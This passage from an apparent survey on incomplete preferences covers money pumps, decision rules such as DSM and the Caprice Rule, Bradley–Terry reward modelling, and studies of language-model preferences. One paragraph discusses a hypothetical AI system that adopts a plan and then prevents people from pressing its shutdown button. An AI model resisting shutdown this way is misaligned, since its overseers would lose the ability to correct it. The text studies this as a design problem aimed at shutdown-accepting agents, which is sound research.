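He also explains how the problem arises by imagining that each completion of your preferences has a voice. On Monday, all of them reject the scuba without money because they rank it below the scuba with $50. Once you put the money with the safari, you can no longer get the scuba with $50. Some of the completions that favoured it now favour the scuba without money. Others still favour the safari with $50, so you can follow through with their support.

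Seamus Bradley argues that his policy can always work, mainly because a completion that supports a whole series of choices also supports each choice in it. An agent that carries out such a series therefore never has to do something that every completion rejects. The argument doesn't cover compromise options such as Levi's phased withdrawal, which no completion ranks first. This is a problem because Bradley wants his theory to permit such options, and he leaves a more general proof for later work.

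He prefers this solution to one in which you make up your mind by identifying with a single completion. The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended a view of this kind for people with uncertain beliefs. Identifying with a single completion would also get you the $50, since every completion that favours putting the money with the safari would then favour taking the safari. But it would change your attitudes more than choosing a box seems to require, and you could never choose a compromise.

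### Whether options out of reach should matter

Under all of these rules except keeping what one has, the agent's history can affect what it may do now. Two agents with the same preferences can face the same choice between B and A−, yet only one is permitted to take A−, because the other gave up A to get there. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the part of the tree still ahead can affect what it is rational to choose.

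In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson applies this to resolute agents too, so he treats the lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost. Elga makes a similar complaint about planning in cases like the holiday puzzle. He finds it hard to accept that what is rational on Tuesday could depend on what happened on Monday if your preferences on Tuesday are the same either way.

A defender of these rules can't easily reply that A− is a worse outcome when the agent could have kept A. Gustafsson rejected the same argument for cyclic preferences, and Seamus Bradley agrees that a difference in history alone doesn't make an outcome different. So the defender has to reject or restrict separability.

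Seamus Bradley says that separability applies only to choosing, not to picking, so your preferences on Tuesday still determine everything they can. This answer depends on how seriously one takes his claim that picking can be more or less rational. If taking the scuba without the money is irrational, then the history has affected what is rational, which Gustafsson denies. If it isn't irrational, the second claim in the puzzle was true. Bradley leaves open whether the option you pick is obligatory or only "recommended", and the dispute with Gustafsson can't be settled until he decides.

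One can instead restrict separability explicitly. An agent's history may then never override a strict preference between its remaining options, but the agent may use its history to choose when it has no strict preference. The restricted principle is still strong enough for the Upfront Money Pump against cyclic preferences, because the agent strictly prefers one option at every choice and so still pays. The pumps against preferential gaps, however, need separability exactly where the agent has no preference. In Gustafsson's derivation of precaution, for example, it no longer follows that swapping B for A− isn't irrational.

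DSM and Seamus Bradley's policy both respect this limit, so the complaint that resolute agents act against their own preferences doesn't apply to them.

The objection that this agent honours sunk costs is weaker than it sounds. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive would rather leave, whereas the agent that keeps B has no preference for A−. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in Psychological Review, even includes the sunk cost effect and people's tendency to keep what they have among the supposed anomalies that a rational account of incomplete preferences helps to explain.

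This reflects a disagreement about what kind of agent a theory of rationality is for. Under separability, an agent can remember what it has done, but the memory should affect its choice only by giving it information about the options ahead. A rational agent with a memory therefore chooses as an agent without one would, provided that they have the same preferences and beliefs about what lies ahead.

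Hedden defends this by arguing that what is rational depends only on your present mental state. Seamus Bradley takes that to imply separability, but this doesn't seem to follow, because an agent that remembers giving up A is in a different mental state from one that never had it. Ruling out memory requires the further premise that preferences and beliefs about the future are the only parts of a mental state that matter, which someone who uses a memory rule will deny.

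An agent without memory is therefore a poor standard for judging preferential gaps, because using memory doesn't require the agent to give up anything it prefers. The agent prefers neither B nor A− to the other, so even if rationality permits it to take A−, it can follow a memory rule and lose nothing by its own preferences. This gives a designer who wants an agent to keep its gaps and avoid money pumps a good reason to give it memory as well as the ability to plan. The remaining worry is trammelling, the possibility that over many choices the same rules make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete.

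## Whether an agent protected from losses still acts

An agent that refused every trade would be safe from money pumps, but it would never get anything better than it already had. Some rules that prevent losses have a milder form of this fault.

### The veto rule

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. Each member vetoes any trade that would lower its own utility. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, or either topping for both together, but they never swap one topping for the other.

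If there are finitely many options, any preferences without a cycle can be represented by some committee of this kind. The committee for the agent in the running example needs only two members, one with k = 5 and one with k = 15, because they disagree exactly where the agent has a gap.

In the single-souring pump, the member with k at 5 vetoes the swap of A for B, so the committee never ends up with A−. In the single-sweetening pump, the same veto keeps the committee at A, although both members prefer A+. The veto is reasonable given how the committee works. If this member allowed the swap, it would be left with B, which it values at 5, because the other member would veto the next swap, from B to A+.

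The table compares the veto rule with three others. DSM is Petersen's rule, which considers whole plans and rejects any that is worse than one that is available now or was available earlier.

| Rule | May end the souring pump with | May end the sweetening pump with | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, one choice at a time | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | Permits a loss and a missed gain |
| Veto | A | A | Requires a missed gain |
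| Memory without planning | A or B | A, B or A+ | Permits a missed gain |
| DSM | A or B | B or A+ | None in these two pumps |

The veto rule produces the second form of paralysis, in which the agent keeps what it has even though it could get something better. The rule always permits the agent to do this, whereas optimality may permit no option at all. But there is no limit to how much the agent can forgo. If each further pair of swaps led to a still better version of A, the committee would still keep the original.

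### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with such a committee. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that its members have a reason to change how it works. They imagine themselves, John and David, having to share a pizza. They get three offers to swap it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new topping.

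The first two columns of numbers below are their utilities. The other two give their chances of ending up with each topping if they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Veto rule | With a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
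| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from getting there through anchovy. So before the offers begin, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second.

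Depending on which offers are likely, this could reduce David's chance of anchovy too much. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery at the start of the contract to decide whether each promise binds, with probabilities that keep the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. In the case above, John's promise always binds and David's binds with probability 7/9. The only effect is to move 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility from 3.024 to 3.072.

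David and John now act like a single agent with one utility function. If David's utility counts twice as much as John's, their combined utility is 0 for cheese, 4 for mushroom, 7 each for pepperoni and anchovy, and 12 for sausage. Following the contract maximizes the expected value of this combined utility, whichever way the lots fall.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to preferences they call strongly incomplete, where the system prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with A+, A and B in the running example. They argue that such a system can always gain from a suitable contract. They also argue that a system without this pattern already acts like a utility maximizer, because its options fall into groups, with no preferences within a group and a clear order between groups. Only utility maximizers would then be stable. If they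 are right, this would weaken the case for making AI systems safer by giving them preferential gaps.

They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it:

- The members might disagree about which offers are likely, so no single pair of probabilities would suit both. Bets or insurance might fix this.
- A topping might be useful for later trades. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, mushroom is worth more than its taste.
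- The argument doesn't work as written if a swap it relies on has no chance of coming up.
- The members look only one trade ahead when they vote, but plan for the whole series when they sign the contract.

The last problem matters most here. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the mixture of foresight and short-sightedness is realistic when something else shapes the agent beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or neural network training.

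### Thornley's reply

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument tests only one rule for agents with incomplete preferences, a veto applied to one trade at a time. He proposes another, which he calls the Caprice Rule:

*Don't make a series of trades if another available series ends in something at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one.*

The agent may pick arbitrarily among the remaining series of choices. Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap anchovy for pepperoni. The Caprice Rule forbids keeping mushroom, so they always end up with anchovy or pepperoni. Mushroom therefore has no probability that a contract could move to pepperoni.

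Thornley thinks this leaves the contract argument with a dilemma. An agent that foresees the offers can avoid missing gains without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee them will miss some gains without noticing, so it has no reason to change.

He accepts that a far-sighted designer might still want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but he shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent will have to choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing a gain is

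0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can't lower the chance of a missed gain by making the agent always choose A or always choose B. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, always choosing B would lower it to 0.4. Lowering it further would require giving the agent foresight, and then the agent could use the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley replies that they can treat the swap as a gamble, working out how likely each later offer is and what they would do if it came.

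This avoids dominated plans. But suppose that in the pizza game with random offers, John and David can also choose between plans by drawing lots. Any plan that no other plan beats for both of them then maximizes some weighted average of their utilities, for much the same reason that the complete class theorem holds. So if they plan well, they will act like a single utility maximizer with or without a contract. Thornley's reply does show that they don't have to change their preferences to act this way, and those preferences still leave open how much weight each man gets.

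### Trammelling

One participant in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that the Caprice Rule itself leads to trammelling, meaning that over many choices the agent comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Each time the agent chooses between two options with a preference gap between them, it seems to acquire a new preference, so it completes its preferences gradually rather than all at once, as a contract would. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

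He also conceded that an agent has a reason to protect its existing preferences, since a future self with other preferences would act against them, but no such reason to protect a gap in them. If an agent with no preference between A and B came to prefer A, it would start choosing A over B, which it doesn't object to now.

Petersen denies that DSM causes trammelling when the agent knows what choices it will face, or at least has beliefs about them. His argument in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* relies on a distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent does. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water stands five metres from each. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat it. But it could just as well have gone to the water, so its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay.

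The same is true of an agent that trades A for B in the souring pump and then refuses A−. The refusal does not establish a preference for B over A−, though it looks like one when viewed by itself. DSM permitted the agent to keep A, and an agent that starts with only B and A− on offer may take either.

No complete ranking matches everything that DSM permits. Such a ranking would have to place B equal to A to match the permitted choices from {A, B}, and equal to A+ to match those from {A, A+, B}. A and A+ would then rank equally, but the agent prefers A+ to A.

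### When new options appear

This answer doesn't cover an agent that discovers options it had never considered. Suppose an agent chooses B from {A, B}, expecting no further choices, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by forbidding the agent to settle on anything worse than what it knew it could have had. The agent knew it could have had A, and A− is worse than A, so it must keep B. The rule therefore forbids a swap between two options when the agent prefers neither, which is real trammelling.

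Petersen proves three results about how far it can go. They all assume that no chance events occur in the series of choices.

1. If the series gets longer but brings no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. The agent may still choose freely among the outcomes that DSM permitted at the start.
2. If new outcomes do appear and preferences are transitive, the choice among a set of available outcomes stays open as long as the agent can't compare any of them with each other and doesn't like any of them less than some other outcome in the series.
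3. If comparability is transitive too, one can sort the outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes. There are then always at least as many outcomes among which the choice stays open as there are classes.

For example, suppose an agent is looking at thirty flats, ten in each of three cities. It prefers cheaper flats to more expensive ones in the same city, but can't compare flats in different cities. Each city is one class, so the choice among the cheapest flats in the three cities always stays open, however many offers the agent has already dealt with. The result doesn't guarantee this for the other twenty-seven flats. The agent might end up always refusing an expensive flat in one city for a moderately priced one in another.

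Transitive comparability is the assumption that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. This is a much stronger assumption than it may look. If the agent considers some disaster worse than both A and B, it can compare A with the disaster and the disaster with B, so it must also be able to compare A with B. A single outcome that the agent considers worse than everything else therefore rules out every gap. A large bonus causes the same problem, since in the running example A plus 6 units is better than both A and B.

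The third result therefore doesn't apply to most realistic agents. The second result doesn't need the assumption, so it still protects the choice between A+ and B+ when the list includes a disaster. A designer who needs to preserve a particular gap should check that nothing the agent might discover is better than either of the two options. Petersen left the combination of unforeseen options and chance events for later work, although he expected similar conclusions.

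### Whether the completion just comes earlier

Wentworth replied to Petersen that distinguishing what is permitted from what is done defines the problem away. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. In his comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he says that this "just frontloads all the trammelling".

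Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Suppose a system has no preference between outcomes where someone presses its shutdown button and those where nobody does. If the system adopts a plan on which nobody presses the button, and then prevents people from pressing it, it doesn't help that another plan was equally permissible. Petersen answers that the permissibility of both plans at the start shows that the system has no reason to make one outcome more likely than the other. He agrees that this isn't enough to make a system accept shutdown, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

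Wentworth seems to be right about a single agent that makes one plan for its whole existence. As the pizza game showed, a good plan for a long series of uncertain offers has to trade one kind of prize against the other at a consistent rate. An observer watching the agent carry out this plan would see little difference between it and an agent with complete preferences.

But the two agents can still behave differently. If an agent with a gap starts the same task a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, it may choose A+ in some and B in others, whereas an agent with k fixed at 7 always chooses A+. Even within one task, DSM lets the agent with a gap switch to another plan that it found acceptable at the start, if that plan is still feasible. Restarting the agent often would therefore keep the gap visible in its behaviour, but it would also erase the agent's memory, so the agent could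 swap A for B in one task and B for A− in the next.

Petersen's answer also doesn't rule out that an agent with no reason to move from B to A will pay to do so anyway. Suppose the agent holds B, and the only offer is A at a cost of 1 unit. Paying would leave it with something worth 9, and B could be worth as little as 5, so DSM permits the payment. If the designer wants the agent not to make such trades, they must add a rule that forbids spending resources to cross the gap.

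### Rules that permit too much

A rule can also fail by permitting nearly everything. Suppose an agent is going to receive A or B, and it can take a separate benefit worth 1 unit. Taking the benefit also raises the chance that it will receive B instead of A by d. The change in its expected utility is

1 + d(k − 10).

When k is 5, this is positive only if d is less than 0.2. So if taking the benefit shifts the chances by less than 20 percentage points, maximality and DSM require the agent to take it. With a larger shift, they permit the agent to turn it down.

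Now suppose k can be anywhere from −90 to 110. A shift of just over one percentage point is then enough to make the benefit optional. If almost everything the agent does has some small effect on outcomes it can't rank, almost nothing is required of it. It won't violate its preferences, but we can't predict much of what it will do from them.

The obvious remedy is to narrow the range of utility functions, but this also makes the gaps easier to close.

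| Range of k | A bonus closes the gap between A and B if it exceeds | A benefit of 1 unit becomes optional if it shifts the chances by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 2 units | 50 percentage points |
| 5 to 15 | 5 units | 20 percentage points |
| −90 to 110 | 100 units | 1 percentage point |

If a designer wants a gap in an agent's preferences to persist even when a large bonus is added to one option, the agent gets less guidance from its preferences. The designer could instead limit the gap to particular kinds of outcome and give the agent complete preferences about everything else, but this doesn't help when the agent's ordinary actions affect those outcomes.

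When a rule permits several options, an agent can choose among them at random, as Thornley suggests, or keep its current holding. Both can be consistent with the same preferences, but they give different results. Keeping the current holding at every step paralyzes the agent, as the veto rule does. If the agent keeps it only when some permitted plan ends with that holding, it still reaches A+ or B in the sweetening pump. The tie-breaking rule therefore needs as much attention as the preferences.

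### Telling the faults apart in behaviour

A single choice between A and B is almost no evidence of which of these faults an agent has. A better test is to start fresh copies of the agent with different holdings, tell them exactly which offers are coming, and see what they end up with. The table assumes that the agent following DSM breaks ties at random.

| Start and offers | Veto rule | Completion with k at 7 | DSM |
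|---|---|---|---|
| Holds A, offered A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| Holds A, offered B | A | A | A or B |
| Holds B, offered A | B | A | A or B |
| Holds A, offered B and then A+ | A | A+ | B or A+ |
| Holds B, offered A and then B+ | B | A | A or B+ |

The first row shows that the agent wants A+. If it then fails to get A+ by way of B, its decision rule or its foresight is at fault. An agent that keeps its original prize in each of the last four rows is paralysed.

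To check for trammelling, the designer can run the second and third tests before and after the agent makes a long series of choices. If the agent sometimes chose A and sometimes B before, but now always chooses A, it acts as if it has acquired a preference. Repeating the tests with fresh copies shows whether the change is permanent or just part of carrying out one plan. The designer also has to rule out indifference by offering the agent A+ in exchange for B and seeing whether it ever refuses.

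Such tests are harder when one can't control the offers or observe each agent separately. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) show how to learn about preferences from aggregate choice data. They give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, which allows for people who may be unable to compare some alternatives, and they bound the distribution of these utilities. With a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, something that influences choices but is unrelated to how people value the alternatives), one can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

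To detect excessive permissiveness, the designer can offer a benefit that slightly changes the chances of A and B, and increase the benefit until the agent always takes it. For the agent in the running example, a shift of 10 percentage points should stop mattering once the benefit exceeds half a unit. If the agent still turns down much larger benefits, either its range of utility functions is wider than the designer intended or its choices don't depend on its preferences. To tell which, the designer can offer the same benefit with no effect on A or B, which an agent that follows its preferences will always take.

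## Building an agent from pairwise comparison data

An agent's designer often has to learn from people what preferences to give it. Developers of language models commonly show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the replies. The usual way of doing this fills every gap in the annotators' preferences before a decision rule can take it into account.

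### From judgments to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use the judgments to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, state it as

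P(X chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))),

where r(X) is the score of X. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable.

Either two scores are equal or one is higher, so the learned ranking is complete. It is also transitive. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, if r(X) is above r(Y) and r(Y) is above r(Z), then r(X) must be above r(Z). Both properties come from the formula, so finding them in a reward model is not evidence about the annotators.

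### How a gap becomes a ranking

Suppose annotators compare each pair of A+, A and B the same number of times. They choose A+ over A 95% of the time, and B ties with both.

| Pair | Share in the data | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

At the best fit, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The data treat A+ and A symmetrically around B, so we can set B's score to 0, A+'s to s and A's to −s. A+ wins 95% of one set of comparisons and 50% of the other, so s has to satisfy

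1/(1 + e^−2s) + 1/(1 + e^−s) = 1.45.

This gives scores of about +0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. These scores turn the gap into a strict ranking of A+ over B over A, which we would also get by fixing k at 10.5 in the running example. Collecting more judgments in the same proportions wouldn't change this, since no choice of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

Perhaps no annotator ranked B between the two versions of A. The percentages would be about the same if each annotator had a preferential gap between B and both versions of A and picked at random, or if half ranked B above both versions and half ranked it below both.

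B's exact position also depends on how often annotators saw each pair. If they had compared B with A nine times as often as either of the other pairs, B's score would be about 0.1 above A's and 0.9 below A+'s. An agent that maximizes these scores would then pay much less to move from A to B, even though the annotators' attitudes hadn't changed.

If the data also include B+, which beats B 95% of the time and ties with A and A+, the best fit gives A and B one score and A+ and B+ a higher one, and predicts that A+ beats B 72.5% of the time. The model now treats A and B as equally good, so adding any bonus to one of them decides the choice. In the case of the two parents, you would have to save your father because of the counselling.

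An agent that always takes the option with the highest score is safe from money pumps. If it holds A+ and a trader offers B and then A, it keeps A+. But an agent that chooses randomly according to the fitted probabilities has a 34% chance of accepting each swap, so it accepts both and ends up with A about 12% of the time, even though it has the same complete ranking.

### A majority cycle

A single score per option also fails to represent some disagreements between people with complete preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three answers:

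| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of three raters prefer answer X to answer Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

Majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle when most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Three annotators are enough to produce one. If each ranks three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches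 certainty, even if annotators tend to rank some answers higher than others. But a single cycle among thousands of answers is enough to rule out a perfect match, so a reward model could still get nearly every pair right.

Liu and colleagues exclude ties from their argument. With ties, a reward model can fail even when the data contain no cycle. For example, the data on A+, A and B contain no cycle, but the model would have to give B the same score as both A+ and A, which is impossible because A+ must score higher than A.

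Zhang and colleagues instead score pairs of answers. They represent each answer as a point in a space with several dimensions and calculate a pair's score from the positions of both points. In two dimensions, the score of X over Y is proportional to the sine of the angle from X to Y. If the three answers are 120 degrees apart on a circle, each beats the next by the same amount. Choosing the circle's radius so that this amount is 0.69 reproduces the two-thirds majorities exactly.

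They tested this on four sets of cyclic judgments, built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted all the judgments correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 62.9% right. Any strict ranking of three options gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the best a Bradley–Terry model could do, though they compare its results to random guessing. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, their model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9% with a small base model, and 91.9% and 90.6% with a larger one.

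This accuracy makes the agent easier to exploit. An agent that follows the majority on each pair prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the Upfront Money Pump works on it as long as a small fee doesn't change any of the majorities. The Bradley–Terry agent, which treats the three answers as equal, won't pay to swap one for another.

Nash learning also uses pairwise scores. Two language models each try to produce the answer that people would prefer to the other's. In this cycle, the models at equilibrium give each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the models mix answers like this exactly when no single answer beats every other by majority. Mixing preserves some variety, but it doesn't give the agent a preferential gap. If only X and Y are available, the equilibrium is always to choose X, so a trader who controls the menu can still lead the agent around the cycle.

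### Collecting data that can show a gap

The designer can instead keep separate scores for each annotator and let the agent prefer one option to another only if every annotator's scores rank it higher. In the example, this leaves a gap between each pair of answers. But annotators make mistakes. If each annotator misjudges A+ and A 5% of the time, ten annotators will agree that A+ is better only about 60% of the time, and a hundred will almost never agree. The designer therefore has to estimate each annotator's scores from many judgments before checking where they agree.

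Using a separate score for each criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, avoids part of this problem, because one can average the annotators' judgments on each criterion. But then even a huge gain in helpfulness can't outweigh a trivial loss in honesty, so the agent would have more preference gaps than the annotators, who might all think that the gain outweighs the loss.

Annotators could also name both options as acceptable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) allow this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, and fit several utility functions to the replies. In their simulated example, a person with two utility functions values one option at 9.1 and 8.88 and another at 9.47 and 3.05. Each option is better on one function, so the person names both. A third option, valued at 7.25 and 1.79, is worse than the second on both functions,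 so the person rejects it when choosing between those two. From 100 such choices, their method recovers two functions that rank the options much as the originals do.

These choices reveal only how each function orders the options. That is enough to apply maximality when outcomes are certain, but expected utilities also depend on the sizes of the differences in utility between options. The designer also needs judgments about gambles to learn those sizes.

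A reply of "both" can also mean that the person is indifferent, has a gap, or slightly prefers one option but can't notice the difference. Benavoli and colleagues model the last case by assuming that people can't tell two options apart when their utilities are within some threshold of each other. The coffee drinker who couldn't taste one extra lump of sugar is an example, and those ties look just like B's ties with A and A+.

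Sweetening tests can separate these cases. When a person replies "both" to A and B, the designer adds a small bonus to A, making A+, and then to B instead, making B+. The bonus has to be big enough that the person chooses A+ over A and B+ over B.

| Reason for answering "both" | A+ or B | B+ or A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A+ | B+ |
| Difference too small to notice | A+ or both | B+ or both, but not "both" in each test |
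| Gap that the bonus doesn't close | both | both |

If B is slightly better than A, a noticeable bonus to A may only cancel B's advantage, and the person will still answer "both". The same bonus added to B increases that advantage, so the person will notice it. The designer should therefore sweeten each side in turn. The designer can then estimate how wide the gap is by raising the bonus until the person chooses the sweetened option. In the running example, this happens at about 5 units.

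These tests take several extra questions per pair, so it makes sense to reserve them for pairs where people answer "both", especially for gaps that the designer wants the agent to keep.

### From the data to a final choice

Suppose the tests show that an annotator has the preferences in the running example. A suitable learned set contains one utility function that ranks B and B+ above A and A+, and another that ranks them below. The designer then has to choose a decision rule that uses this set.

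In the souring pump, the agent holds A+ and the trader offers B and then A. Both functions rank A+ above A but disagree about B. DSM, Petersen's rule for choosing plans, therefore permits plans that end with A+ or B. The table compares this agent with agents that learned from the forced choices described at the start of the section.

| What the designer fits | How the agent chooses | Final result |
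|---|---|---|
| One score per option | Highest score | A+ |
| One score per option | Fitted probabilities | A+ 66%, B 22%, A 12% |
| One score per pair | Higher score, with a coin toss for ties | A+ 50%, B 25%, A 25% |
| Two utility functions | Maximality, one choice at a time | A+, B or A |
| Two utility functions | DSM | A+ or B |

Scoring pairs fits all three percentages perfectly, but the resulting agent loses most often among those whose chances the table gives. The learned ties don't indicate that the agent could move from A+ to B and then to A. Keeping the gap in the data therefore doesn't protect the agent unless its rule also considers past options.

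The agent that takes the highest score never loses anything here, and it is much simpler to build. But it will pay to swap A for B, and to swap B for A+, although the annotator wouldn't prefer either swap even if it were free. Whether avoiding these payments justifies the extra work of building a more complex agent depends on how much harm the payments could do.

### What forced choices show about language models

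Researchers have used the same kind of data to measure the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, to see how consistently a model chose the same one.

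Larger models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of emerging completeness. Among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. (The newest models in the study date from 2024.)

The low rate of cycles is some evidence that these models rarely choose at random. If a model tossed a coin for two of the three pairs in a set, its answers would form a cycle 25% of the time, whatever it did with the third pair. So if its answers are independent, a rate below 1% means that the model can be tossing a coin for two pairs in fewer than about 4% of the sets. But a model could have a preferential gap between two options and still choose the same one every time. For example, an agent that always took B over both A and A+ would look decisive, and its choices would contain no cycle.

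Forced choices show only what a model picks from each pair. In Nishimura and Ok's account, the ranking that an agent is sure of may have gaps, and an observer can't see it directly.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must state its choice in a single token, it picks the token exactly as in the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. The model's internal scores for the possible answers play the role of utilities, and a higher score makes an answer more likely. Any model that answers in this format therefore seems to have a utility for each option, even if it would have said that it had no preference.

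Mazeika and colleagues found cases that might have reflected a gap in a model's preferences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. As further evidence, they show that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into ties, makes utility functions fit the models' other choices better.

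A gap would produce all of these results, since it too would close if the money more than tripled or fell by two thirds, and averaging would turn it into a tie. A better test would offer $3,010 instead of $3,000. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,010 over the car in both orders. If it still answered "A" in both, while consistently choosing $3,010 over $3,000, that would be evidence of a gap. Forced choices can therefore reveal a gap, but only when the questions include small improvements.

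The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* could also hide a gap. It gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of random variation. Suppose A and A+ each have a standard deviation of 1, B has a standard deviation of 10, and B's average is halfway between the other two. The model can then predict that A+ beats A 95% of the time but beats B only 55% of the time, close to the data in the earlier example. Anyone who looked only at the averages would see a complete ranking with B in the middle.

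*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Any single ranking with the same kind of independent noise on every option satisfies this condition. The data on A+, A and B violate it. A+ beats A 95% of the time and A ties with B, so A+ should beat B at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 50% of the time.

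The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 50 items in each of four tasks. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a self-driving car might sacrifice. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

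Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several complete rankings, which the model draws with different probabilities. On held-out pairs, this mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the sacrifice dilemmas.

This doesn't establish that the models have preferential gaps, because the same thing happened with factual questions. Two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third by population, while the ranking with the most weight placed it forty-first. That is confusion about Denver rather than a difficulty in comparing values. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings they infer. Letting the models answer "both" and then sweetening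 each option would be a better test for gaps.

Their findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. The two studies shared only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and a model can fail the stricter test without producing many cycles. Two items from the same task, such as two jokes, may also be harder to rank than a kayak and a fall in poverty.

Both studies present each pair in a separate prompt, so we can't infer from their results how often a trader could exploit a model within one conversation. Suppose a model ranks B above A+ with probability w, and otherwise ranks B below A. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, it will swap A+ for B and then B for A with probability w(1 − w), which is 24% when w is 0.6. If it keeps the same ranking throughout, it will never make both swaps. Measuring exploitability requires a known series of offers, as in the previous section's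 tests.

### Incomplete preferences in an assistant that accepts shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose can also make an AI system less willing to accept supervision. They suppose that a person with two utility functions makes each forced choice by a weighted average of the two, with weights that vary a little from one choice to the next. In the running example, this means drawing a new value of k each time. If k averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the person always chooses A+ over A, but chooses A+ over B only about 84% of the time. Someone who assumes that the person has a single utility function will treat the other 16% of choices as mistakes.

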